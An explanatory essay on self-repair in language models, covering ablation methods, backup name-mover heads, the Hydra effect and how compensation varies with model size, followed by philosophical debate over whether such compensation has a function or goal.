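# Self-repair in language models: backup heads, the Hydra effect and whether compensation has a purpose

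## How researchers disable part of a model and measure what happens

When researchers disable one part of a large language model during a run, later parts often change their outputs, and much of the lost effect on the model's answer comes back. This is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named one form of it after the monster of Greek myth, because when some heads are cut off, others become more important.

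Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. Researchers in the field disable parts of a model to learn what those parts do, but the results can mislead them if the rest of the model compensates for the loss. They disagree about how to explain this compensation. Some describe it as one part taking over another's function, while others suspect it is a side effect of the model's arithmetic or of the experiment itself.

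### One prediction, step by step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. McGrath and colleagues used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right continuation is "baseball".

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models the list has 2,880 entries, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. In the standard description, from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each layer computes an output from the current stream and adds it to the stream. A later layer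 can cancel what an earlier one added, but only by adding its negative. The final residual stream at a position is therefore the sum of the original token vector and every output that components have added there. A "component" is anything that adds to this sum, from a whole layer down to a single neuron.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, 64 per layer in gpt-oss, and each head adds its output independently of the others. Heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. In the Wagner prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last position, where the token is "of". That token has nothing to do with baseball players, so attention heads must have brought in any information about Wagner that the stream holds there. MLP layers consist of many neurons and transform what is already in the stream, one position at a time.

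After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream by rescaling it by its own size, as it also does to the input of each layer. A fixed matrix, the unembedding, then converts the rescaled vector into one raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers usually subtract the average logit before they measure anything.

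Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit for "baseball" is also a sum, with one term per component, if we hold the normalization factor at its value from that run. For example, one head might add 0.5 and an MLP layer might subtract 0.3. Each component's term is its direct effect on the logit.

Some recent models have a more complicated residual stream. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes one widened into several parallel streams, which the model mixes from layer to layer. Much of the self-repair research relies on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Chinchilla, which have a single stream.

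### Taking a component out

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with something else during a run. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this method to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer that a brain region contributes to a behaviour if damaging the region impairs that behaviour.

Unlike an injured brain, which may relearn what it has lost, a language model relearns nothing under ablation, because training has ended and its weights stay fixed. Researchers run the same text twice, once unchanged (the clean run) and once with the component's output replaced. Information flows only forward through the network, so layers before the ablated component produce exactly what they produced in the clean run. Later components compute the same functions as before, and their outputs differ only because their inputs do, so the next run without the replacement is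 clean again. The whole response happens within a single forward pass, one trip from tokens to logits. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore treats the pass as a deterministic causal system in which the prompt is the only outside input.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is the easiest choice, but a rather arbitrary one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for a component's output. Later components may never have received such an input in training. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over many texts, which keeps what the component always contributes and removes what was specific to this text.

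Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output the same component produced on a different text. The replacement is therefore a value the model really produces, and the choice of text determines what information the experiment removes. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of running the model on "The Colosseum is in" with replacement values from "The Louvre is in". This changes the information about the landmark but preserves what the prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence gives a location. An unrelated text would disturb more. Single resamples are also noisy. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation, and the ablated layer's direct effect fell to about zero on average but varied a good deal between individual replacements.

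The choice of replacement strongly affects the measured damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information that later components needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and it may also "spoof" those components by feeding them false information or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant value that hurts the model least. They tested this method on GPT-2 Small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". This task is called indirect object identification, and much of the research on self-repair uses it. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 18% of the damage under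 resample ablation and 33% of the damage under mean ablation.

On their reasoning, the remainder is all spoofing, since the best constant contains no more information about the text than the other replacements do. If that is right, most of the effect an ordinary ablation measures on this task comes from inserting an unusual value rather than from removing the original one. A later component's behaviour could then be a response to strange input rather than to the loss. The choice of replacement doesn't change every result, though. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran zero ablations on six tasks in five models, repeated them with mean ablation, and came to the same conclusions.

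Ahmad and colleagues suggest placing all three methods on one scale, which they call the dose. In their experiments, a model judges statements true or false. At dose +1, the component carries its normal signal. At 0, the part of the signal that distinguishes true from false is gone, and at −1, the component carries the signal for the opposite answer. A zero or mean ablation also corresponds to some dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it, and it varies from prompt to prompt.

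### Direct effect and total effect

Researchers can measure a component's effect on a logit in two ways. The direct effect is how far the logit moves when they change the component's output and hold every other component at its clean value. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is how far the logit moves when everything later in the model can respond to the change.

A toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how much a component's direct and total effects can differ. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the pair by producing a high logit for "Prize". The head adds nothing to that logit directly, so its direct effect is zero. But ablating the head makes the completion fail because the neuron no longer receives the copied "Nobel", so the head's total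 effect is large and entirely indirect.

McGrath and colleagues explain why one would expect ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as its direct effect predicts. Ablation removes what the layer itself added to the right answer, which is the direct effect. It may also do further damage by breaking later components that relied on the layer's output.

It is reasonable, but not guaranteed, that an ablation will do at least as much damage as the direct effect predicts. This expectation assumes that later components either do worse after the change or are unaffected by it, but the architecture also allows them to contribute more to the right answer. In Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model with about seven billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that for most prompts and layers the ablation did less damage than the direct effect predicted.

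### Putting a number on the gap

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this gap into a measure:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token when researchers ablate a head and let later components recompute their outputs. ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If no later component depended on the head and normalization did not change, the two would be equal and self-repair would be zero.

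In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. They ablate the head by replacing its output with its output on an unrelated text, which adds roughly nothing to that logit, so ΔDE is about −0.5. The logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the part of the loss that the rest of the model made up for.

The formula can give values below zero or above the size of the original effect. The table shows different outcomes for the same head, and only the 0.3 case comes from Rushing and Nanda.

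| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | 0 | no repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | overcorrection |

In downstream breakage, later components do worse without the head, and the total loss exceeds the direct loss. McGrath and colleagues had expected this outcome. In overcorrection, the correct token scores higher with the head disabled than with it intact. Rushing and Nanda observed this on individual tokens, sometimes by a wide margin.

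Some heads lower the correct token's logit, and for these a negative value can indicate self-repair rather than breakage. If one contributes −0.5 and ablating it raises the logit by only 0.2, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Later components have restored part of the downward push, which Rushing and Nanda also count as self-repair.

Reporting repair as a percentage of the original effect is unreliable because most heads have hardly any direct effect on most tokens, and dividing by a number close to zero produces absurd percentages. Rushing and Nanda therefore often restrict their averages to the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect is largest. They also acknowledge that the measure covers only direct effects. For the "Nobel" head above, the formula would return a large negative number but would not show whether another head had begun to copy "Nobel" in its place.

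Because the logit is a sum, researchers can break the 0.3 down by source. Rushing and Nanda split self-repair into changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in the direct effects of later MLP layers, and a remainder due to normalization. These parts can have different signs. For example, later heads might add 0.25 and normalization 0.10 while the MLP layers subtract 0.05, for a total of 0.3.

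The same calculation works for damage milder than ablation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used deliberately crude rounding to reduce the weights of ten attention heads in the small model Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision. They measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names in sentences about people like Mary and John. The ten heads' direct contribution to that gap fell by 1.70 logits, but the gap shrank by only 0.54. The rest of the model, whose weights were unchanged, made up the other 1.16.

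Researchers usually describe a result like this by saying that the rest of the model compensates. They may be using the word only as a name for the difference between two measurements. They may also mean that later components have the function of standing in for damaged ones, or even that the model has a goal that it acts to protect. Which of these does the evidence support?

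## What the ablation experiments found

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while checking their explanation of how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs indirect object identification. In their example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

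They traced this behaviour to a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task, and sorted its 26 heads into seven classes. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first "John" or to the word after it, meaning they give those positions a large weight when computing their outputs. These outputs encode that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. At the last position, "to", four more heads use this information to reduce the attention that three name mover heads give to "John". The name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output, which raises its logit.

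The researchers checked that name movers copy names in general by calculating what each would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to the same names but lower their logits.

Most functions in this circuit are performed by more than one head, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known ones at once, replacing each head's output with its mean over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names, so that no name repeated and there was no right answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to roughly 3.4, even though the name movers had the largest positive direct effects on it.

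The researchers then measured every head's direct effect again, with the name movers still ablated. Heads that had added a little to the logit difference now added most of it. Wang and colleagues picked eight that had a clear effect and didn't already belong to another class, and named them backup name mover heads. The negative name movers also pushed the right name down less than before, and one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), now pushed it up. So only part of the recovery came from other heads taking over the name movers' job.

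Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers in the intact model, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". The researchers acknowledge that their cut-off, an effect above 2%, was arbitrary. Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, can't have responded to the ablation. They are in layer 9 with two of the name movers, and heads in the same layer run in parallel. The third name mover is in layer 10, so the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 were the same with and without the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues therefore left these two heads out of their own test of this circuit.

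Ahmad and colleagues shifted the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9 step by step towards the opposite answer and measured how ten later heads responded. Head 10.7, the negative name mover, responded most, about seven times as strongly as the next head. Heads 10.1 and 10.6, two of the four backups that most resemble name movers, showed no measurable response. Wang and colleagues had ablated three name movers and averaged out the signal rather than shifting it, so the two experiments needn't agree head by head. Still, the new result suggests that the label "backup" fits some of these heads badly. Rushing and Nanda add that on ordinary text the backup heads sometimes move names in the intact model too.

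The circuit was still incomplete with the backup heads included. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit behave differently from the whole model, and found some for which the gap between the two logit differences was as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original value. Components outside the circuit must therefore matter a great deal once certain heads are removed. The researchers said it was unclear why or how the model compensates, and guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

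### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues were trying to automate ablation studies when they noticed how much a network's computation changes after each ablation. They studied a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, on a different task, recalling facts. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation of self-repair.

They used 1,209 factual prompts like the one about Honus Wagner. On every prompt, they ablated each of the 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers in turn. They tracked the logit of a single token, the one the intact model ranked first, whereas Wang and colleagues had compared two names.

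In one of their examples, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than it had in the clean run, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this pattern the Hydra effect. Many of the later MLP layers had lowered the answer's logit in the clean run, which they call erasure, and these layers lowered it less after the ablation.

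A toy model in the same work illustrates why either response can hide an ablation. Suppose that one component supplies a signal x, which equals u as long as the component is intact, and that a later component adds f:

y = x + f

There are two simple ways for the output y to stay the same when x is ablated. The later component can always cancel the earlier one, so that f = −x and y is zero before and after the ablation. Or f can be zero while x is intact and take x's original value, u, once x is gone, so that y is u both times. An experimenter who looks only at the output sees no change in either case, but if f = −x, the signal never reached the output, so the ablation left nothing to repair.

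McGrath and colleagues next measured the size of the response across the whole dataset. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared this sum, prompt by prompt, with the ablated layer's original direct effect. If later layers didn't respond, the sum would always be zero. If they made up the entire loss, it would equal the lost direct effect, and a line fitted through the 1,209 prompts would have a slope of one. For attention layers, the slope stayed below one everywhere past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

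The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This means that layer 23's contribution to the answer on a given prompt predicts quite accurately how much the later layers will change when it is ablated, not that they repair 92% of the damage. The relation was weaker at other layers. Early layers have almost no direct effect, although ablating them does a lot of damage, and very late layers have few layers after them that could respond.

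The source of the response also changes with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, changes in later attention layers contributed considerably more to the response than when they ablated deeper ones. By layer 22 the MLP layers mattered more, and at layer 23 almost the whole response came from MLP layers cancelling less. The strongest correlation in the study therefore comes from a layer where attention layers hardly take over from one another. McGrath and colleagues obscure this by attributing the 92% to the Hydra effect, which would mislead readers who take that name to mean that other attention heads take over.

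The researchers concede in a footnote that the name "Hydra effect" doesn't entirely fit the myth, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the ablations still do damage on average, whereas the mythical Hydra grew back more heads than it lost.

Because McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers, they couldn't tell which heads within layer 20 had changed. They also couldn't tell whether that layer restored only the logit or also the information that other components would have received from layer 18.

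### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies relied on prompts that call for one particular skill. Self-repair might have been peculiar to such prompts, or to removing several heads at once. Rushing and Nanda tested this by ablating single heads on ordinary text. Their main example is Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens of The Pile, the large, varied text collection it was trained on. They used resample ablation and recorded how much the logit of the correct next token changed.

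Many heads mattered less, on average over the million tokens, than their direct effects predicted. Rushing and Nanda found the same in other Pythia models, in GPT-2 and in Llama-7B, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was partial, and ablating a head usually still made the model perform worse.

Self-repair occurred even for some heads in the last layer, where later attention heads or MLP layers can't explain it. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP layer within one layer read the same input and run in parallel, so only the final normalization can compensate for the loss of a last-layer head. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, it can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

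Self-repair varies a lot from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted results for four heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. Two of the heads showed clear repair on average, but on any single token the rest of the model might restore far less than the head had contributed, or overcorrect.

A third head, number 14 in layer 20, had large direct effects that had no clear relation to the results of ablating it. The researchers take this as a sign that the model repairs some heads almost completely. That is possible, but a moderate loss would also be hard to see in such scattered data. Noise from single resample ablations may cause some of the scatter.

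McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's direct effect was often a poor guide to the damage done by ablating it, possibly because removing a whole layer is too drastic. Rushing and Nanda expected cleaner results from ablating single heads, but they found the same mismatch. They concluded that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for every late head, fits the data, and that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues dispute the second conclusion.

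The model may not compensate at all for the loss of some heads. Rushing and Nanda have the impression, which they call anecdotal, that induction heads are among these. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated passage.

An experiment in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) appears to point the other way. The researchers fed several models repeating blocks of random tokens and ablated the five heads in each model that showed this behaviour most strongly. GPT-2 medium lost only 4.7% of its gain from the repetition, and GPT-2 large only 3.6%. The researchers describe these as extreme cases of compensation, while in four other models the five heads did matter on their own. However, a small loss is weak evidence of self-repair, because other heads may have been doing the same work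 all along, in which case no later component would have had to change to maintain performance. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing the later components' outputs with and without the ablation.

### Newer and larger models

In 2026 Gupta and colleagues tested larger models on the same task, using sentences about people like Mary and John. They ablated what they call retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, much like the name movers in GPT-2 small. When they set the ten strongest of these heads to zero in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits of the loss. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of this by contributing more to the right answer. Heads that suppress the answer supplied another 0.32 by suppressing it less, and normalization accounted for the rest. Wang and colleagues had seen both of these changes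 in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues also found self-repair in Llama 3.1 8B.

Gupta and colleagues then asked how self-repair changes with model size. Pythia suits this question because its developers trained models of many sizes on the same data in the same order. In each of six models, they ablated enough retrieval heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured how much of that reduction reached the output on 2,000 new sentences.

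| Pythia model | Direct loss (logits) | Loss at the output (logits) | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The last column is calculated from the unrounded values of the other two. In the three smaller models, the response exceeded the loss, so they favoured the right name slightly more without these heads. Rushing and Nanda had seen such overcorrection on individual tokens, and here it appears in the average. The models with 2.8 billion or more parameters made up less than half of the loss.

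The table suggests a sudden drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, but it contains only one model of each size. The researchers' error bars measure variation between sentences, not how much a second training run would differ. The trend also appeared when Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the retrieval heads' weights instead of setting the heads to zero. The share of the loss that reached the output then rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in OPT, a family of models from Meta. When they removed half of all heads at random, they found no clear trend with size.

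Models of similar size also repaired the loss by different means. In Pythia-410M, most of the repair came from weaker suppression of the answer. In Pythia-1B, weaker suppression contributed nothing, but other attention heads more than made up for the loss, and a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive changes. In Pythia-12B, it took 34 heads to reach that share, and the changes in all the heads outside the suppressing group added up to only 0.07 logits. That sum understates what the 34 heads do. When Gupta and colleagues held them at their clean outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the ablation, the loss at the output grew by about 0.30 logits. Changes in other heads may cancel much of the benefit, though the researchers didn't test this.

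The size trend doesn't fit easily with the earlier result from Chinchilla 7B, in which later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Pythia-6.9B is almost the same size and recovered 32%. But the two studies differ in the task, the kind of component ablated, the replacement value and the score, so size could matter a good deal within one task and still predict self-repair poorly in general.

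Ahmad and colleagues studied four instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, as they judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons and measured the response of 81 later units, most of them far smaller than a head. Of these, 52 shifted in the direction that offsets the change, 16 shifted in the direction that adds to it, and 13 showed no reliable response. The researchers had chosen units whose weights connect them to words such as "true" and "wrong", so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole. But the results show that compensation also occurs in models newer than GPT-2 and its contemporaries. It was also present in the versions of these models from before instruction tuning.

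*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removed blocks from an image model that combines attention with another kind of layer, and found a similar compensation. As a control, the researchers disturbed the model by the same amount at the same place, but in a way unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. This makes it less likely, at least in that model, that the compensation is a general reaction to any large disturbance.

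Researchers have mostly used short prompts with one right answer, such as a name, a fact or a verdict, although Rushing and Nanda took measurements on ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues say other capabilities still need to be tested, and Ahmad and colleagues say it is an open question how their results carry over to tasks where a model writes its own text. Every measurement described here concerns a single next token, so these experiments don't show whether a model that loses a component compensates over a long answer, or in a chain of reasoning where an early mistake could affect every later step.

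The experiments also cover a limited range of language models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters. None is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP weights, and none has several parallel residual streams, as DeepSeek-V4 does. If the decline that Gupta and colleagues found in Pythia continues, self-repair on their task may be weak in the biggest models. It is too early to say, because the evidence for that trend comes from one task and two families of models.

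## The case that compensation serves an end

Researchers tend to describe self-repair as serving a purpose. McGrath and colleagues write that language models exhibit "not just redundancy but actively self-repairing computations". When they ablate one attention layer, a later one "appears to take over its function", and they call some of their example results "self-healing". Wang and colleagues' term "backup head" also suggests a purpose, since a backup exists to stand in for something else.

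Rushing and Nanda report that they at first assumed models were "intentionally self-repairing". They became more cautious when they found that normalization produced some of the repair. They think much of the rest may also be a by-product, but they don't claim to have shown this.

Nobody seems to have defended the original assumption for attention heads. McGrath and colleagues measured changes in direct effects, and their measurements would be just as valid if described in neutral words. The purposive language is therefore only a manner of speaking when applied to heads, though it could still turn out to be accurate. Philosophers and biologists have argued since at least the 1940s about when a thing without a mind acts for an end, and several of their answers require neither consciousness nor foresight. By those standards, the claim that a backup head serves an end is less far-fetched than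 it sounds.

### Two kinds of function, and goals

Someone who says that a backup head is there to replace the name movers could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is about the head's causal role. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity of the whole system. On this view, a backup head has the function of restoring the right name if the model can still produce that name after the ablation and the head's response helps explain how. The function doesn't depend on how the head came to respond this way.

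Larry Wright in 1973, and later Ruth Millikan, tied function to history instead. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is the heart's selected function. This kind of function doesn't need a planner. Ayala (1970) argues in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* that natural selection is mechanistic yet accounts for the end-directed structures of living things. In a language model, the selecting process might be training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error.

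The strongest of the three claims is that the head, or the model, has a goal. Goals belong to activities rather than to parts. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

A spare tyre shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. The spare is in the boot because cars get punctures. If a designer's choice counts as selection, replacing a punctured tyre is the spare's selected function, even in a car that never has a puncture. But the spare has no goal, because when a tyre bursts it does nothing until the driver fits it. If another car runs into the back of this one and the spare absorbs some of the impact, it plays a causal role in protecting the passengers, although nobody put it there for that.

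A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warm enough. The heating runs for longer if someone opens a window and less if someone lights a fire. Many theorists are willing to say that the thermostat has a goal, because the difference between the actual and the set temperature controls what it does. A thermostat whose parts had come together by accident would regulate the room just as well.

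| Case | Causal role | Selected function | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare tyre replacing a burst one | yes | yes | no |
| Spare tyre absorbing a collision | yes | no | no |
| Thermostat regulating a room | yes | yes | yes |
| The same device assembled by accident | yes | no | yes |

The last row shows that a goal doesn't imply a selected function. The goal claim has the strictest requirements for present behaviour, but only the selected-function claim requires a particular past.

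An activity can have both a goal and a selected function, and the two can differ. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Experimenters can use lamps to confirm that the plankton respond to light. Wright thought the movement's function was to secure a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks it is more likely something like avoiding predators, but he agrees that the function needn't be the goal. Similarly, a head could respond to how strongly the residual stream already favours a name, while training might have preserved the head because it kept the model from being overconfident.

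### Behaviour steered by its own error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the best-known attempt to define purpose without reference to minds. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between the current state and a goal.

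Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They don't count every useful machine as purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its orderly movement doesn't lead towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can equally well fire at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because signals from the target correct its course. This is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls behaviour that reduces it.

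Their classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it. Their example is a frog striking at a fly. The strike is probably too fast for new information to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before it ends. The frog needs a signal from the fly at some point, but it can receive that signal before it moves. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that is continually corrected by feedback about its error.

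A language model is hard to place on this scale. Although no head can retry after receiving the final answer, later heads read what earlier components have contributed to it. The interpretation most favourable to purpose is that the residual stream records progress towards the answer, and each layer can correct errors left by previous layers.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also have replies to two possible objections to attributing purpose to a network. The first is that a forward pass is deterministic arithmetic. They answer that purpose in their sense is compatible with determinism, since a torpedo's course is both determined and purposeful. The second is that nothing inside a transformer looks like an intention. Their method considers only how an object's output relates to its input, so an unfamiliar internal mechanism can't rule out purpose.

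### The same end by different means

Other philosophers look for goals in how an object behaves across many cases. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* still bases a definition of goal-directedness on R. B. Braithwaite's 1947 concept of plasticity. In Okasha's reconstruction, Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the same end state by different routes and from different starting points. It is persistent if it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it.

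Nagel's example is the water content of blood, which stays near 90% in mammals. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes how the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in whatever direction restores the level.

*Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018), an abridged chapter from a 1945 book by the marine biologist E. S. Russell, lists the marks of goal-directed activity. The one that most resembles self-repair is that when an organism normally reaches a goal by several methods and one fails, greater use of the others may make up for it. A wound, for instance, closes partly because the tissue beneath it contracts and partly because skin cells spread over it. Russell cites a report that if an experimenter blocks either process, the other speeds up and the wound heals in the normal time.

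Compensation can also be immediate. An insect that loses a leg changes its gait at once, and legs that used to move alternately may now move together. A dung beetle without its hind legs pushes its ball with its middle legs and the stumps. So the speed of self-repair doesn't rule out a purpose. Compensation doesn't have to be complete either. The same beetle is helpless without its front legs, but nobody concludes that it never had the goal of moving the ball.

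These examples make the best case for the purposive reading. GPT-2 XL recovered by more than one route when Gupta and colleagues disabled ten of its heads, and in Chinchilla 7B the response to losing layer 23 closely followed the size of the loss. If a biologist saw an organism respond like this to an injury, few people would object to the word "compensation" or ask whether the organism had intended it. Russell would have objected to using the word for a machine, because he believed that no inorganic system shares the directiveness of living things. But he based his list on observable behaviour, so others can apply it more widely than he did.

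Behavioural marks of goal-directedness apply to too many systems. Bedau's example is a marble in a bowl. It returns to the bottom from any side and after any push that doesn't knock it out, so it is both plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies with a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band. Gravity and the local temperature, which changes the band's length, affect the swing independently, but this doesn't give the pendulum a goal. If Nagel requires two independent restoring forces instead, Bedau offers a steel pendulum above a magnet, which meets that requirement and still has no goal.

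Nagel then required that the system's own organization produce the balance. A Watt governor, for example, adjusts the supply of steam as a steam engine's speed changes. Once someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of its arms, so the laws of nature alone didn't link the two. But Bedau points out that smashing the bowl also ends the marble's tendency to return. He concludes that the whole approach fails because it leaves out values.

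Other accounts use different criteria for goals. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses Francis Heylighen's view that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of the range from which it returns to a certain state. Heylighen excludes the marble by restricting goals to systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that a flow of energy keeps going. *Agnosiophobia* instead suggests a spectrum that includes the marble as a very simple case. *A Matter of Time* (2026) ties goals to an organization that maintains the conditions of its own continued existence, and contrasts this with machines, whose goals usually come from outside. That standard would rule out attention heads, since a head doesn't cease to exist when the model picks the wrong name.

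Self-repair could resemble the marble's response, because simple arithmetic could also push a logit back towards its old value. It supports the goal claim only if it differs from the marble's response in some way that an experiment can detect.

### When a goal is the best prediction

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a method of predicting what an object will do by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the object ought to believe and want, then predicts that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess program can rarely predict its next move from its code, but may predict it quite well by assuming that the program wants to win and can see the obvious threats. For Dennett, an object that this method predicts reliably really does have beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact about them to discover inside it.

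Bennett argues in *Cognitive ethology* that talk of beliefs and desires rests on a broader theory of goals, which needs a reliable generalization covering different means to the same end. If an animal's goal is to eat, it will kill when killing leads to eating and climb when climbing does. If it always climbs, whether or not there is food at the top, an observer has no reason to mention eating when explaining the climbing.

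The intentional stance is most useful when the mechanism is too complicated to follow. Researchers have all of a language model's weights and can calculate exactly what any head will do by running the model, but one run doesn't give them a rule for predicting the next. The claim that compensation has a goal would be justified if "later heads will do whatever restores the right name" predicted the results of new ablations better than any simple mechanical rule, such as "this head always offsets a fixed share of what it reads".

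Even then, it would be unclear whether the goal is in the model or only in the description. Okasha distinguishes three views of goal talk in biology: it may state an objective fact, reflect a habit of seeing human traits everywhere, or be a useful device that isn't literally true. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes a passage in which Nagel recalls that people once thought even falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed. He leaves open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis, or whether the same system may count as either depending on the observer's perspective.

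### Goals that grow back

In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel (2026) proposes deleting the explicit statement of an AI system's goal to see whether the goal grows back. He thinks that in most present systems it would not, because the goal was only a line in a prompt and the system would have pursued the opposite goal just as readily. A person's honesty is different because it also exists in habits, memories and relationships from which it could regrow.

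Goertzel therefore distinguishes three grades of having a goal. A system stores a goal if it contains a statement of it. The goal is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself don't lead away from it. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) had already tried to make this condition precise. A system possesses a goal if, after the goal is deleted, the system's own processes regenerate a roughly equivalent one that controls behaviour again.

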